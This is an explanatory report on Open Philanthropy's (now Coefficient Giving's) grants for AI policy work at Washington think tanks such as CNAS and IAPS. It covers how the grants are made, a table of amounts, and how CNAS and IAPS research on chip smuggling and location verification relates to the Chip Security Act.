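# Open Philanthropy's Grants to Washington Think Tanks Beyond CSET and RAND

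## The funder, the think tanks and how a grant is made

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a San Francisco organisation that chooses causes, looks for people working on them and advises wealthy donors on whom to fund. It is the largest funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Some of that money goes to Washington think tanks, which study public policy and try to inform the people who make it. Its best-known grants of this kind went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the RAND Corporation. It has also funded AI work at other institutes, chiefly the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), with smaller sums going to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Wilson Center, the Center for Strategic and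 International Studies and others. People disagree about how much this money shapes what officials hear about AI.

### Where the money comes from

The organisation began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). But for most of its history, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its people worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". By the time it was renamed Coefficient Giving, they had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* reports that large shares went to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective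 altruism community, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because other donors had joined it. Outsiders still confused Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures, which discouraged others from joining. The second reason it gave matters more to anyone tracing the grants. The word "open" had advertised an unusual degree of transparency, including published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert, and the organisation found that it could not keep this up as it grew. With the new name, it also turned its internal programmes into funds that several donors can join. Each fund now has its own page of featured grants, replacing a single central database.

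Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, which supplied roughly four-fifths of the total. The AI safety grants published for that year add up to an estimated $400 million, not counting any that were unpublished. CSET alone received about $102 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists $55 million to launch the centre and two later grants of $8 million and $38.92 million. RAND, which had received earlier support, was given $6 million in July 2024 to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who had been CSET's first director. Most grants to the other Washington institutes are far smaller, such as the $400,000 over two years for the Wilson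 Center's seminars on AI.

### From first conversation to public page

A grant usually starts when an investigator on the funder's staff picks out a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes what normally follows. The investigator sends senior colleagues a short note and, if they like the idea, spends one to three months looking into it. The applicant puts in about 20 hours over that time, explaining the work, why it would matter, what might go wrong and what a larger or smaller sum would buy. The investigator then writes a fuller case, and managers and senior leaders decide, often within a week or two. Some senior staff also have a small pool of money for "discretionary" grants that skip the standard approval.

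Once the staff have conditionally approved a grant, the company that employs them generally sends a formal recommendation to a sister body or an outside partner such as Good Ventures, which carries out legal checks, makes its own decision and pays the grant. This is why the grant pages and Good Ventures' own website use the wording "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant". In practice the donor's decision is close to a formality. More than 99.5% of the grants that the staff had conditionally approved went on to receive funding, and most of the exceptions were cancelled or postponed at the grantee's request. Since the staff effectively make the decision, it is fair to call these Open Philanthropy's grants even though the money is somebody else's.

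Luke Muehlhauser, who came to direct the funder's work on AI governance and policy, investigated most of the early AI policy grants, including those to CSET and the Wilson Center and several to CNAS. He had previously been executive director of MIRI, a research institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Luke Muehlhauser*, a profile by Natália, Crowley and David_Kristoffersson. Claire Zabel investigated a 2018 grant to CNAS, as Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk* records, and Trevor Levin recommended the gift to RAND.

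Coefficient Giving supervises grants lightly once it has paid them. By default it asks for no formal written report, though the law requires one in some cases, such as grants that involve lobbying. The grant's investigator commonly checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Renewing a grant requires a new investigation, which looks at what the grantee did with the last one. If the funder has influence over a think tank, it most likely comes from this renewal process, because the grantee is free to publish what it likes but knows that Coefficient Giving will judge its next application.

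The public sees very little of this process. Communications staff draft a short page, the investigator approves it, and the grantee can sometimes suggest corrections. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* commits the organisation to publishing almost all its grants and lists the exceptions. One exception is relevant to policy work. Open Philanthropy may leave a grant on a contentious political issue unpublished if the details would help the grantee's opponents prepare, so a missing page is weak evidence that no grant exists.

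Four kinds of grant come up repeatedly:

- General support is money that the grantee may spend on any of its work. IAPS received $11.5 million on these terms in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*.
- A project grant pays for a stated programme, researcher or output. Open Philanthropy made one to CNAS for work on AI and security by Paul Scharre, a researcher there.
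- A planning grant is a small sum for working out whether a larger project is worth doing. CNAS had one of these as well, for exploring possible AI governance projects.
- An exit grant eases the end of a funder's support. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, received one in July 2024, listed in Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*.

The distinction between general support and project grants matters most for the funder's influence. The funder has a say in the subject of a project grant, while general support formally gives it none, though it will already have decided that it likes what the organisation does. Coefficient Giving sets a higher bar for general support and expects the grantee's future plans to stay close to its past successes.

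### Why pay a think tank?

Think tanks publish reports, but much of their other work happens in person. Their researchers testify before congressional committees, brief officials and legislators' aides, and answer questions at short notice when a bill or a rule is moving. When IAPS launched, it offered both long research and quick briefings driven by what decision-makers needed, and warned in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that some of its work would not be public. People also move between think tanks and government, with officials joining think tanks when they leave office and researchers leaving to take up government posts. Matheny ran the intelligence community's research agency before CSET. Jenny Marron, whose promotion IAPS announced in *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*, served at the National Security Council and the State Department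 before coming to lead the institute.

The funder's hopes for this kind of work rest partly on an example from the end of the Cold War, which Muehlhauser described in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation, which produced a report on the Soviet arsenal by Ash Carter and others. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced legislation that Carter helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Muehlhauser offered this only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve, and did not argue that AI resembles the Soviet arsenal. Because the example was chosen after it had succeeded, it also tells a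 donor little about the odds of success. But it does show how a foundation can help bring about a law by paying for expertise and introducing the experts to legislators.

Muehlhauser was much less sure which laws to hope for. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. The essay calls this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. It matters because a chance of harm lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect. It is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 a unit. If there is also a 30% chance that it does 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units and the cost rises to $100,000 a unit. Open Philanthropy therefore leaned towards research, training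 and better advice for governments, and away from campaigning for particular rules.

Open Philanthropy made its fullest case for funding advice when it launched CSET. It argued that demands for government action on AI would grow and that the effects would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so in 2019 it was most useful to fund a supply of well-informed advisers. It agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report that the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS, that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and it thought advisers should correct this. It also paid for outreach about the report. One of its reservations was that a new centre might draw attention to AI and bring on heavy regulation too early.

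Open Philanthropy's grant to the Wilson Center paid for a series of AI policy seminars, which congressional staff, executive branch staff and some members of Congress later attended. Open Philanthropy wrote that the series could inform decisions in Washington and could also "identify and empower influential experts", which it described as a key component of its AI policy strategy. Influence was therefore a stated purpose of the grant, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the funder wanted experts who would reach particular conclusions.

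Open Philanthropy responds that it funds people who disagree with it and with one another. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen describe think tanks as "institutional homes" for safety and security researchers and cite two papers on AI and biological weapons. In one, researchers found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. In the other, RAND researchers found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy had funded both groups. This is decent evidence against the idea that it buys conclusions, but not against a milder kind of influence, since both papers address the question it wants Washington policymakers to ask, which is whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

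Coefficient Giving's recent call for AI governance proposals, which closed on 25 January 2026, fits this milder reading. The *Request for Proposals* covered six subjects, including policy development, law, international governance and technical work such as compute governance, which is policy that acts on AI through the chips and data centres it needs. It excluded work without major relevance to catastrophic risk. Applicants could come from anywhere on the political spectrum, and the organisation expected many strong ones to differ from its staff, though it said familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their chances. For research, it generally preferred people at institutions such as think tanks. A first grant would typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year, and the money might come from Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists. Coefficient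 Giving has since moved staff time from open calls to finding and filling gaps itself, which gives more weight to its own view of what is missing. In his March 2026 letter, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned colleagues against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### CNAS and IAPS

CNAS is an established national security institute that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007. Within its first decade, it had received money from more than 250 foundations, companies and individuals, as well as from government contracts. It studies AI along with many other subjects, including drone warfare and competition with China. CNAS takes no institutional positions, and each author is responsible for what they write. It publishes a list of its donors every year and accepts contributions on the written condition that it keeps full control of the content.

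IAPS is much younger and works only on AI. Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* announced it in late 2023. Rethink Priorities, a California think tank, is still its legal sponsor, and the institute answers to its board. IAPS researchers concentrate on frontier AI security, international strategy and compute policy, including export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 IAPS added ten staff and chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants. It accepts money only from non-profit funders and individual donors, which protects it from the AI industry's influence but leaves it fewer alternatives if a large foundation stops funding it.

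The same grant can therefore have different effects at the two institutes. CNAS had a reputation, a staff and a list of subjects before Open Philanthropy paid for any AI work there, so one can ask what changed afterwards and whether researchers with other funding were writing the same things. IAPS has no such baseline. Its founders set out from the start to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which is also Open Philanthropy's aim. The money is very unlikely to have changed their views, but it can greatly affect how many people they employ and how often officials hear from them.

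## What the grant and donor records show

Between July 2018 and June 2025, Open Philanthropy published about $35 million in grants for AI work at seven policy institutes other than CSET and RAND. CNAS and IAPS received 83% of that money. The total is roughly a third of what CSET received between 2019 and 2021.

The table lists these grants, followed by six that a stricter count would exclude because Open Philanthropy filed them under another heading or because the recipient is not clearly a think tank. Including them raises the total to about $53 million. A dash marks a missing date or term.

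| Grantee | Date | Amount | Term | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Oct 2020 | $116,744 | — | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | Oct 2020 | $24,350 | — | Planning possible AI governance projects | Open Philanthropy |
| CNAS | Sept 2021 | $101,187 | 18 months | Working group on military AI | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | 3 years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
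| CNAS | June 2025 | $8,324,325 | 3 years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Jan 2024 | $3,011,895 | — | Salaries and operating costs | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Apr 2024 | $828,049 | — | Salaries and operating costs | Good Ventures |
| IAPS | Apr 2025 | $11,510,081 | 2 years | General support | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | July 2018 | $400,000 | 2 years | AI policy seminars | Open Philanthropy |
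| Wilson Center | Feb 2020 | $368,440 | 2 years | Continuing the seminars | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | June 2020 | $496,540 | — | Additional seminars | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | Apr 2021 | $291,214 | — | Pilot of AI policy training | Good Ventures |
| Wilson Center | After Apr 2021 | $2,023,322 | 2 years | AI training for congressional staff and others | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Endowment | Mar 2022 | $597,717 | 2 years | Matt Sheehan's project on international AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
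| Carnegie Endowment | Apr 2025 | $443,732 | 2 years | Matt Sheehan's research, now also covering frontier AI companies | Good Ventures |
| Foundation for American Innovation | June 2023 | $552,500 | — | AI safety policy research and advocacy | Open Philanthropy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | — | Exit grant for the same work | Good Ventures |
| Institute for Security and Technology | May 2025 | $240,597 | — | AI chip export controls | Open Philanthropy |
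| CSIS | Sept 2020 | $118,307 | — | Planning projects on AI accidents and technological competition | Good Ventures |
| *Borderline cases* | | | | | |
| CNAS | Aug 2017 | $260,000 | — | Richard Danzig's outreach on technological risk | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | Sept 2018 | $400,352 | — | More outreach by Danzig | Open Philanthropy |
| Institute for Progress | Oct 2021 | $2,215,000 | 18 months | Research and advocacy, including on immigration and science | Open Philanthropy |
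| Institute for Progress | Mar 2023 | $9,341,660 | 3 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2024 | $3,000,000 | 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | — | $3,000,000 | 2 years | General support | Open Philanthropy |

### From single projects to whole programmes

Open Philanthropy's earliest grants to CNAS funded specific work. The $260,000 grant of August 2017 was for Danzig to revise and publish a manuscript on technological risk, host a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it broadly agreed with many of Danzig's concerns and thought the former Navy secretary "a particularly good person to spread this type of message" among national security officials. Danzig had already drafted the manuscript, so the grant paid for more officials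 to hear his argument and wasn't the source of it. The 2018 renewal extended the audience to national security leaders abroad.

The 2020 and 2021 grants addressed much the same risk, that rival powers might accidentally cause a disaster with a technology they don't fully control. CSIS received money to plan work on AI accidents during technological competition. CNAS received $101,187 for a working group of American, Russian, Chinese and European experts. Open Philanthropy said the group's subject was confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict. These sums were small by Open Philanthropy's standards, and CNAS's three AI grants from those two years totaled $242,281.

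In July 2022 CNAS received $5,149,398, about 21 times as much as those three grants together. That grant averaged $1.7 million a year over its three-year term. The June 2025 grant averages $2.8 million a year, 62% more. It arrived just as the earlier grant was due to run out, so CNAS could continue its AI work without a gap. But CNAS's AI researchers also had to satisfy the funder at that point or find nearly $2 million a year elsewhere.

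IAPS grew faster. It received its first grant in January 2024, within months of its launch, and a smaller one that April. If those two grants had to last until the next one in April 2025, IAPS was receiving about $3.1 million a year. The 2025 grant provides about $5.8 million a year, twice the current rate for CNAS. If the grant's two-year term began with the award, it will run out around April 2027, and Coefficient Giving will have to decide by then whether to renew it.

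More than half of the $35 million, about $20 million, came in April, May and June 2025. The programme was much smaller before then, and research that CNAS or IAPS published in 2023 or 2024 cannot be a result of the larger grants.

Open Philanthropy published shorter explanations as its grants grew. It gave two paragraphs to the $260,000 grant for Danzig, naming the product, the audience and its reasons. It described the $8.3 million grant to CNAS in two sentences, saying only that the money supports "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance" and follows the 2022 grant. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* gives that grant a name, the "AI Security and Stability Program". The two large CNAS grants and the three IAPS grants make up 82% of the $35 million, and none of their descriptions mentions a specific report, researcher or policy.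 The CNAS grants are formally project grants, but "AI policy and governance" is broad enough to let CNAS choose nearly everything except the field.

### The smaller grants

The smaller grants have more informative descriptions. The Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington, received five grants totaling about $3.6 million. The first three paid for seminars and the last two for training meant to give congressional staff and other policymakers better access to technical expertise. The money was more for reaching an audience than for research, and it is the clearest example in the table of funding aimed directly at Congress.

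Open Philanthropy renewed the seminars in February 2020 with a $368,440 grant, whose purpose is described differently on two pages. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center* expresses the hope that the seminars would "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington and empower "one or more influential thinkers". Open Philanthropy's own page says they would inform discussions and decisions, and empower experts. The two descriptions could both be true, but the first is of an attempt to get AI onto the agenda and the second is of a service to people already discussing it. Wilson Center staff reviewed the second version before publication, as CNAS staff did for several pages about CNAS grants, so these statements of purpose are partly public relations.

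Open Philanthropy's two grants to the Carnegie Endowment both support work led by Matt Sheehan, a researcher there who studies AI in China. The first was worth $299,000 a year, and the second, which came through an open request for proposals, is worth $222,000 a year. Because the grants fund one person's research over several years, their influence is relatively easy to check by comparing what Sheehan wrote before March 2022 with what he wrote later.

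The Institute for Security and Technology's grant is only $240,597, but it has the clearest policy aim of these grants. In *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025), the institute said it would investigate compliance failures and develop a framework to strengthen chip export policy and enforcement. The project starts from the view that the controls should work better, and its stated aims do not include assessing whether they are a good idea. That does not make its findings wrong, and the institute may well have held this view before the grant, but funding like this does shift the balance of research towards one side of an ongoing dispute.

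The Foundation for American Innovation received $976,000 in all. Its second grant was an exit grant, and Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* gives no reason for it. Planning grants evidently don't commit the funder to further support. CSIS's does not appear to have led to anything larger, whereas CNAS's much smaller one came 21 months before a $5 million grant.

### Where to draw the line

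Some of the largest sums in the table are borderline cases. Open Philanthropy has given $11.6 million in two grants to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on AI among other subjects. That is nearly as much as it has given CNAS for AI. But it filed both grants under innovation policy, and the 2023 award is general support. An early description of that award on Good Ventures' *Institute for Progress* page mentions high-skill immigration, metascience (the study of how science is done) and biosecurity, but not AI. Some but not all of this money should count as AI funding. Danzig's two grants are also hard to classify, though less so. Open Philanthropy filed them under global catastrophic risks, and AI was one of the risks the manuscript covered. CNAS also received $250,000 for a report on the lessons of COVID-19, which is not an AI grant but is part of its relationship with Open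 Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy made separate $3 million awards to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Responsible Innovation, though the similar names and terms make them look like one grant entered twice. Open Philanthropy describes ARI as a nonprofit advocacy organisation. The Center for Responsible Innovation combines policy research, education and what Open Philanthropy calls "AI-related issue promotion". ARI openly campaigns for policies, so its grant shouldn't be used as evidence about think tanks, which are supposed to follow their research. The grant does show that by 2024 the funder was paying for advocacy as well as advice, although it had earlier leaned away from campaigning for particular rules.

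ARI also received money from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which gave it a single grant of about $2.9 million in 2024, according to Impala, a database of nonprofit finances. A search of Good Ventures' grants alone could therefore miss money that Open Philanthropy's staff directed.

### How dependent are CNAS and IAPS?

CNAS has many other donors. The InfluenceWatch page *Center for a New American Security* lists $6,665,000 from Pentagon contractors, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and Northrop Grumman, and $2,805,001 from foreign governments, including Japan, South Korea and Germany. InfluenceWatch is run by the conservative Capital Research Center. Some of these donors have their own stake in what CNAS writes about military technology and China. If funding shapes the institute's work, Open Philanthropy is one of several donors that could influence it, and their interests may differ.

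Other foundations also pay for AI work at CNAS. In June 2024 the Carnegie Corporation, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, renewed its support for research on competition with China in quantum technology and AI. The two-year grant, described in Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security*, also continued unofficial dialogues with Chinese and Russian experts on military AI. This work is close to what Open Philanthropy funded in 2021, so Carnegie's support weakens any claim that CNAS took up the subject only because one donor cared about it. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave $156,770 towards helping the government detect and respond to threats from advanced AI. Founders Pledge's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* cites "existential threats to global safety" among the reasons for the grant,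 an outlook similar to Open Philanthropy's.

These figures don't include CNAS's annual revenue, so they don't show what share of it comes from Open Philanthropy. At $2.8 million a year, the current grant would be 28% of a $10 million budget and 14% of a $20 million one. A share for the whole institute could mislead, because the researchers whose independence is in question work in the AI programme and are probably far more dependent on Open Philanthropy than CNAS as a whole. If CNAS lost this grant, the AI programme might have to lay people off, while its work on drones or defence budgets would survive.

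IAPS's dependence on Open Philanthropy is harder to measure because the institute operates under the legal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities. A sponsored project ordinarily files no tax return of its own, and its income is combined with the sponsor's. The two grants made in 2024 paid for "staff salaries and other operational costs". If an employee costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the current grant would pay for about 29 people. Because the grants cover core costs and the institute limits whose money it accepts, it very likely depends heavily on Open Philanthropy, though the exact percentage is unknown.

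### What the records leave out

Grant amounts can change after publication. Open Philanthropy first posted CNAS's 2022 grant at $4,816,710 and later raised it by $332,688. With the revised figure, the yearly rate rose by 62% between the two large CNAS grants; with the original, it rose by 73%. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* dates the change to April 2024 but gives neither the old amount nor a reason. The Wilson Center's training grant fell from the $2,023,322 in the table to $2,011,251. The Institute for Progress award of March 2023 began as one grant of $7.8 million and became three worth $9.3 million. Good Ventures' page on the institute's first grant lists two different amounts, $2,115,000 in the heading and $2,215,000 in the text. These discrepancies are too small to alter the overall pattern, but they are a reason to distrust any total given to the exact dollar.

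Missing grants are a bigger problem. New entries typically take up to a few months to appear, and some combine several similar grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* also still exempts politically sensitive work from publication, which could easily include AI policy work in Washington. Outsiders cannot tell how much this matters. A 2026 list of funders, the *AI safety funder bulletin*, bases its figures for Coefficient Giving on the public grants of two funds, and its compiler did not know the total of the nonpublic grants.

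The written summaries also stop in mid-2025, right after the largest grants to CNAS and IAPS. Later database entries lack the short accounts of purpose that make up most of the evidence here. The summaries therefore can't be used to determine whether CNAS or IAPS has received another grant since.

Since 2023 Open Philanthropy has left most recipients' names off its published grants to individuals, so a think tank researcher could receive one without outsiders being able to tell. It also published only some of its contracts, chiefly those for research that resembled a grant. A footnote to Muehlhauser's 2020 essay on AI governance grantmaking is a partial remedy for the early years. It lists every grant up to then that Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for its effect on AI governance, whatever the grant's official heading. A current version of that list would settle most of the arguments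 about what to count.

Open Philanthropy also supports think tanks through fellowships. It funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's own technology policy fellowship in 2022 also paid some of the organisations that hosted its fellows. A think tank can gain a researcher this way without a grant under its own name, and the sum of the grants in the table would not include that researcher's salary.

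Some of the money spent in Washington is also hard to identify from grant records. GovAI, an AI policy institute that began at Yale and has long received Open Philanthropy grants, had no permanent staff in Washington until recently. In November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office there and said it hoped to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens. Any general support it receives can now pay for work in Washington, even if the grant title doesn't mention the city.

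General support is the hardest to trace because an institute can spend it on anything from reports to private briefings to rent. A project grant can also free up money for other work. If Open Philanthropy pays for AI research that CNAS would have done anyway, CNAS can spend the savings elsewhere, so the grant may in effect fund a study of drones. The dates and amounts of grants can show when an institute had the means to do more AI work, but finding out whether the money changed its work requires reading what its researchers wrote before and after.

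## What the funded think tanks published and what came of it

Few of the think tanks' publications can be matched to a particular grant. The clearest match is *Technology Roulette*, Richard Danzig's 2018 report for CNAS. Open Philanthropy wrote that its August 2017 grant "allowed Dr. Danzig to produce" it, though Danzig already had a draft by then. Most of what CNAS and IAPS publish on AI comes from programmes or whole institutes that Open Philanthropy supports, so usually one can show only that the authors worked there during the funding. Connecting a grant to a law that resembles the think tanks' recommendations is even harder. Chip smuggling is the best subject to try this with, because researchers at CNAS and IAPS wrote about it together and Congress may soon pass a bill on it.

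### Danzig's warning about superiority

Danzig addressed CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) to national security officials, whose main goal was to stay technologically ahead of every possible adversary. Danzig accepted that superiority helps deter attacks, but deterrence only affects people who are choosing whether to attack, so it does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its inventors do, and they may spend less on making it safe. Each American advance can therefore increase the number of complex, poorly understood systems in the world and the ways they can interact. Danzig concluded from the history of nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems that the American security establishment would sometimes "lose control of what it creates".

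Danzig thought that nobody could reliably estimate these risks or stop them from growing, and that the usual safeguard of keeping a human "in the loop" would help little. He mostly recommended ways to limit the damage. The military should plan for accidents with some of the energy it puts into planning for attacks. Engineers should plan for failure and recovery when they design a system, because it may be impossible to fix once everyone depends on it. Washington should also work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, contingency plans and treaties, since a pathogen or AI system that another country releases by accident could do as much harm in America as an American one.

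CNAS launched the report on 4 June 2018 at an event hosted by Paul Scharre. The panel included a programme manager from the intelligence community's research agency and the director of an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Open Philanthropy wanted Danzig to reach officials like these, so the event is good evidence of access, but it doesn't indicate whether either agency changed a programme or a budget afterwards. The closest follow-up at CNAS was the 2021 working group on military AI, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

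### Chips with a built-in licence

CNAS and IAPS researchers first published together on AI chips in October 2023. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, by Tim Fist, then at CNAS, and Erich Grunewald, then at IAPS, surveyed the smuggling and made four recommendations to American policymakers. IAPS had already published its own report on the subject. CNAS was 15 months into its first large AI grant, which could have paid for Fist's time, but IAPS had not yet received the first of its published grants.

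In January 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers went further in *Secure, Governable Chips*, another joint project of the two institutes. They thought export controls worked poorly alone, because broad controls cost American chip companies sales and encourage foreign buyers to look elsewhere, and smugglers get around them anyway. They proposed building part of the enforcement into the hardware. A security module on each high-end data-centre chip would check for up-to-date software and, where the rules demanded it, a valid operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working once its key expired. The same hardware could let an AI developer prove how much computation a training run had used without handing over the data, which would help countries check each other's compliance with a future AI agreement.

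Much of this technology already exists. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But engineers seldom design the commercial versions to withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the chip. Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop versions that could. They asked the White House to set up a working group, led by the government's standards agency, to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips. They also wanted the Commerce Department to give companies that built the mechanisms better access to foreign markets, such as through easier licensing for lower-risk customers in China.

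The third joint paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, June 2025), argued that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls. China had a long history of obtaining restricted American technology with few penalties, and American chips were faster, more plentiful and better supported by software than anything Chinese buyers could get legally. Grunewald and Fist used a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. The top of that range is at least twenty times the bottom, so the estimate is much better evidence that smuggling is common than it is for any particular figure. In a separate article, *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Grunewald urged the government to "strengthen, not weaken" its controls.

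### How to check where a chip is

A less drastic idea than the operating licence is to check where a chip is and leave it running. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares several ways of doing this and finds that the most promising measure the delay in a signal. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds (2.5 each way) means the chip is no more than 750 kilometres from the server. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip sold to a Singaporean company was not in China.

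The owner of a smuggled chip can delay its reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than is physically possible. Network congestion also causes delays, so a late reply does not prove smuggling, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look. According to the technology news site TechSpot, Fist told reporters that the method could determine which country a chip is in. It would not identify the building, and it might not identify the country if the chip is near a border.

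A smuggler who extracted the secret key could leave a decoy in Singapore to answer the server while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its small physical quirks, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of the chips. Their work suggests that location checks are feasible but not yet hard to cheat.

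### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate bill. As first introduced, the House bill would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials can tell whether anyone has diverted them. Permitted mechanisms include location checks through a trusted server and periodic audits at the customer's site. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that Commerce could choose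 audits alone, and that a company with advance warning could move its contraband before the auditors arrived.

The bill also leaves out the most distinctive proposal in *Secure, Governable Chips*. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, had told Reuters of plans for a bill that would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The second measure is close to an operating licence. But the Chip Security Act rules out requiring anything that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", a point CAIS Action Fund stresses when defending the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. Congress has therefore dropped the part of the agenda for which the CNAS and IAPS researchers would have had the best claim to credit, while taking up the part that many other people also supported.

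The committee vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, though Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. By July, senators planned to add the bill and two related measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. The first measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The second, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

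As of 4 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law, but it is closer than ever. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to put all three bills into the defence package. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. Both chambers must still pass the package and President Trump must sign it. Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure from the previous year's defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

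### Supporters and opponents

Open Philanthropy funded several of the bill's supporters or their allies. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said that the government had "no reliable way" of knowing where chips go after export. The Institute for Security and Technology announced its project on chip export enforcement two weeks after Foster and the other members introduced the House bill. The institute promised a plan for several agencies to enforce the controls together, with help from other countries. A congressional aide who consulted CNAS, IAPS, the Institute for Progress and the Institute for Security and Technology might reasonably have taken their agreement for four independent opinions, although all four had Open Philanthropy grants.

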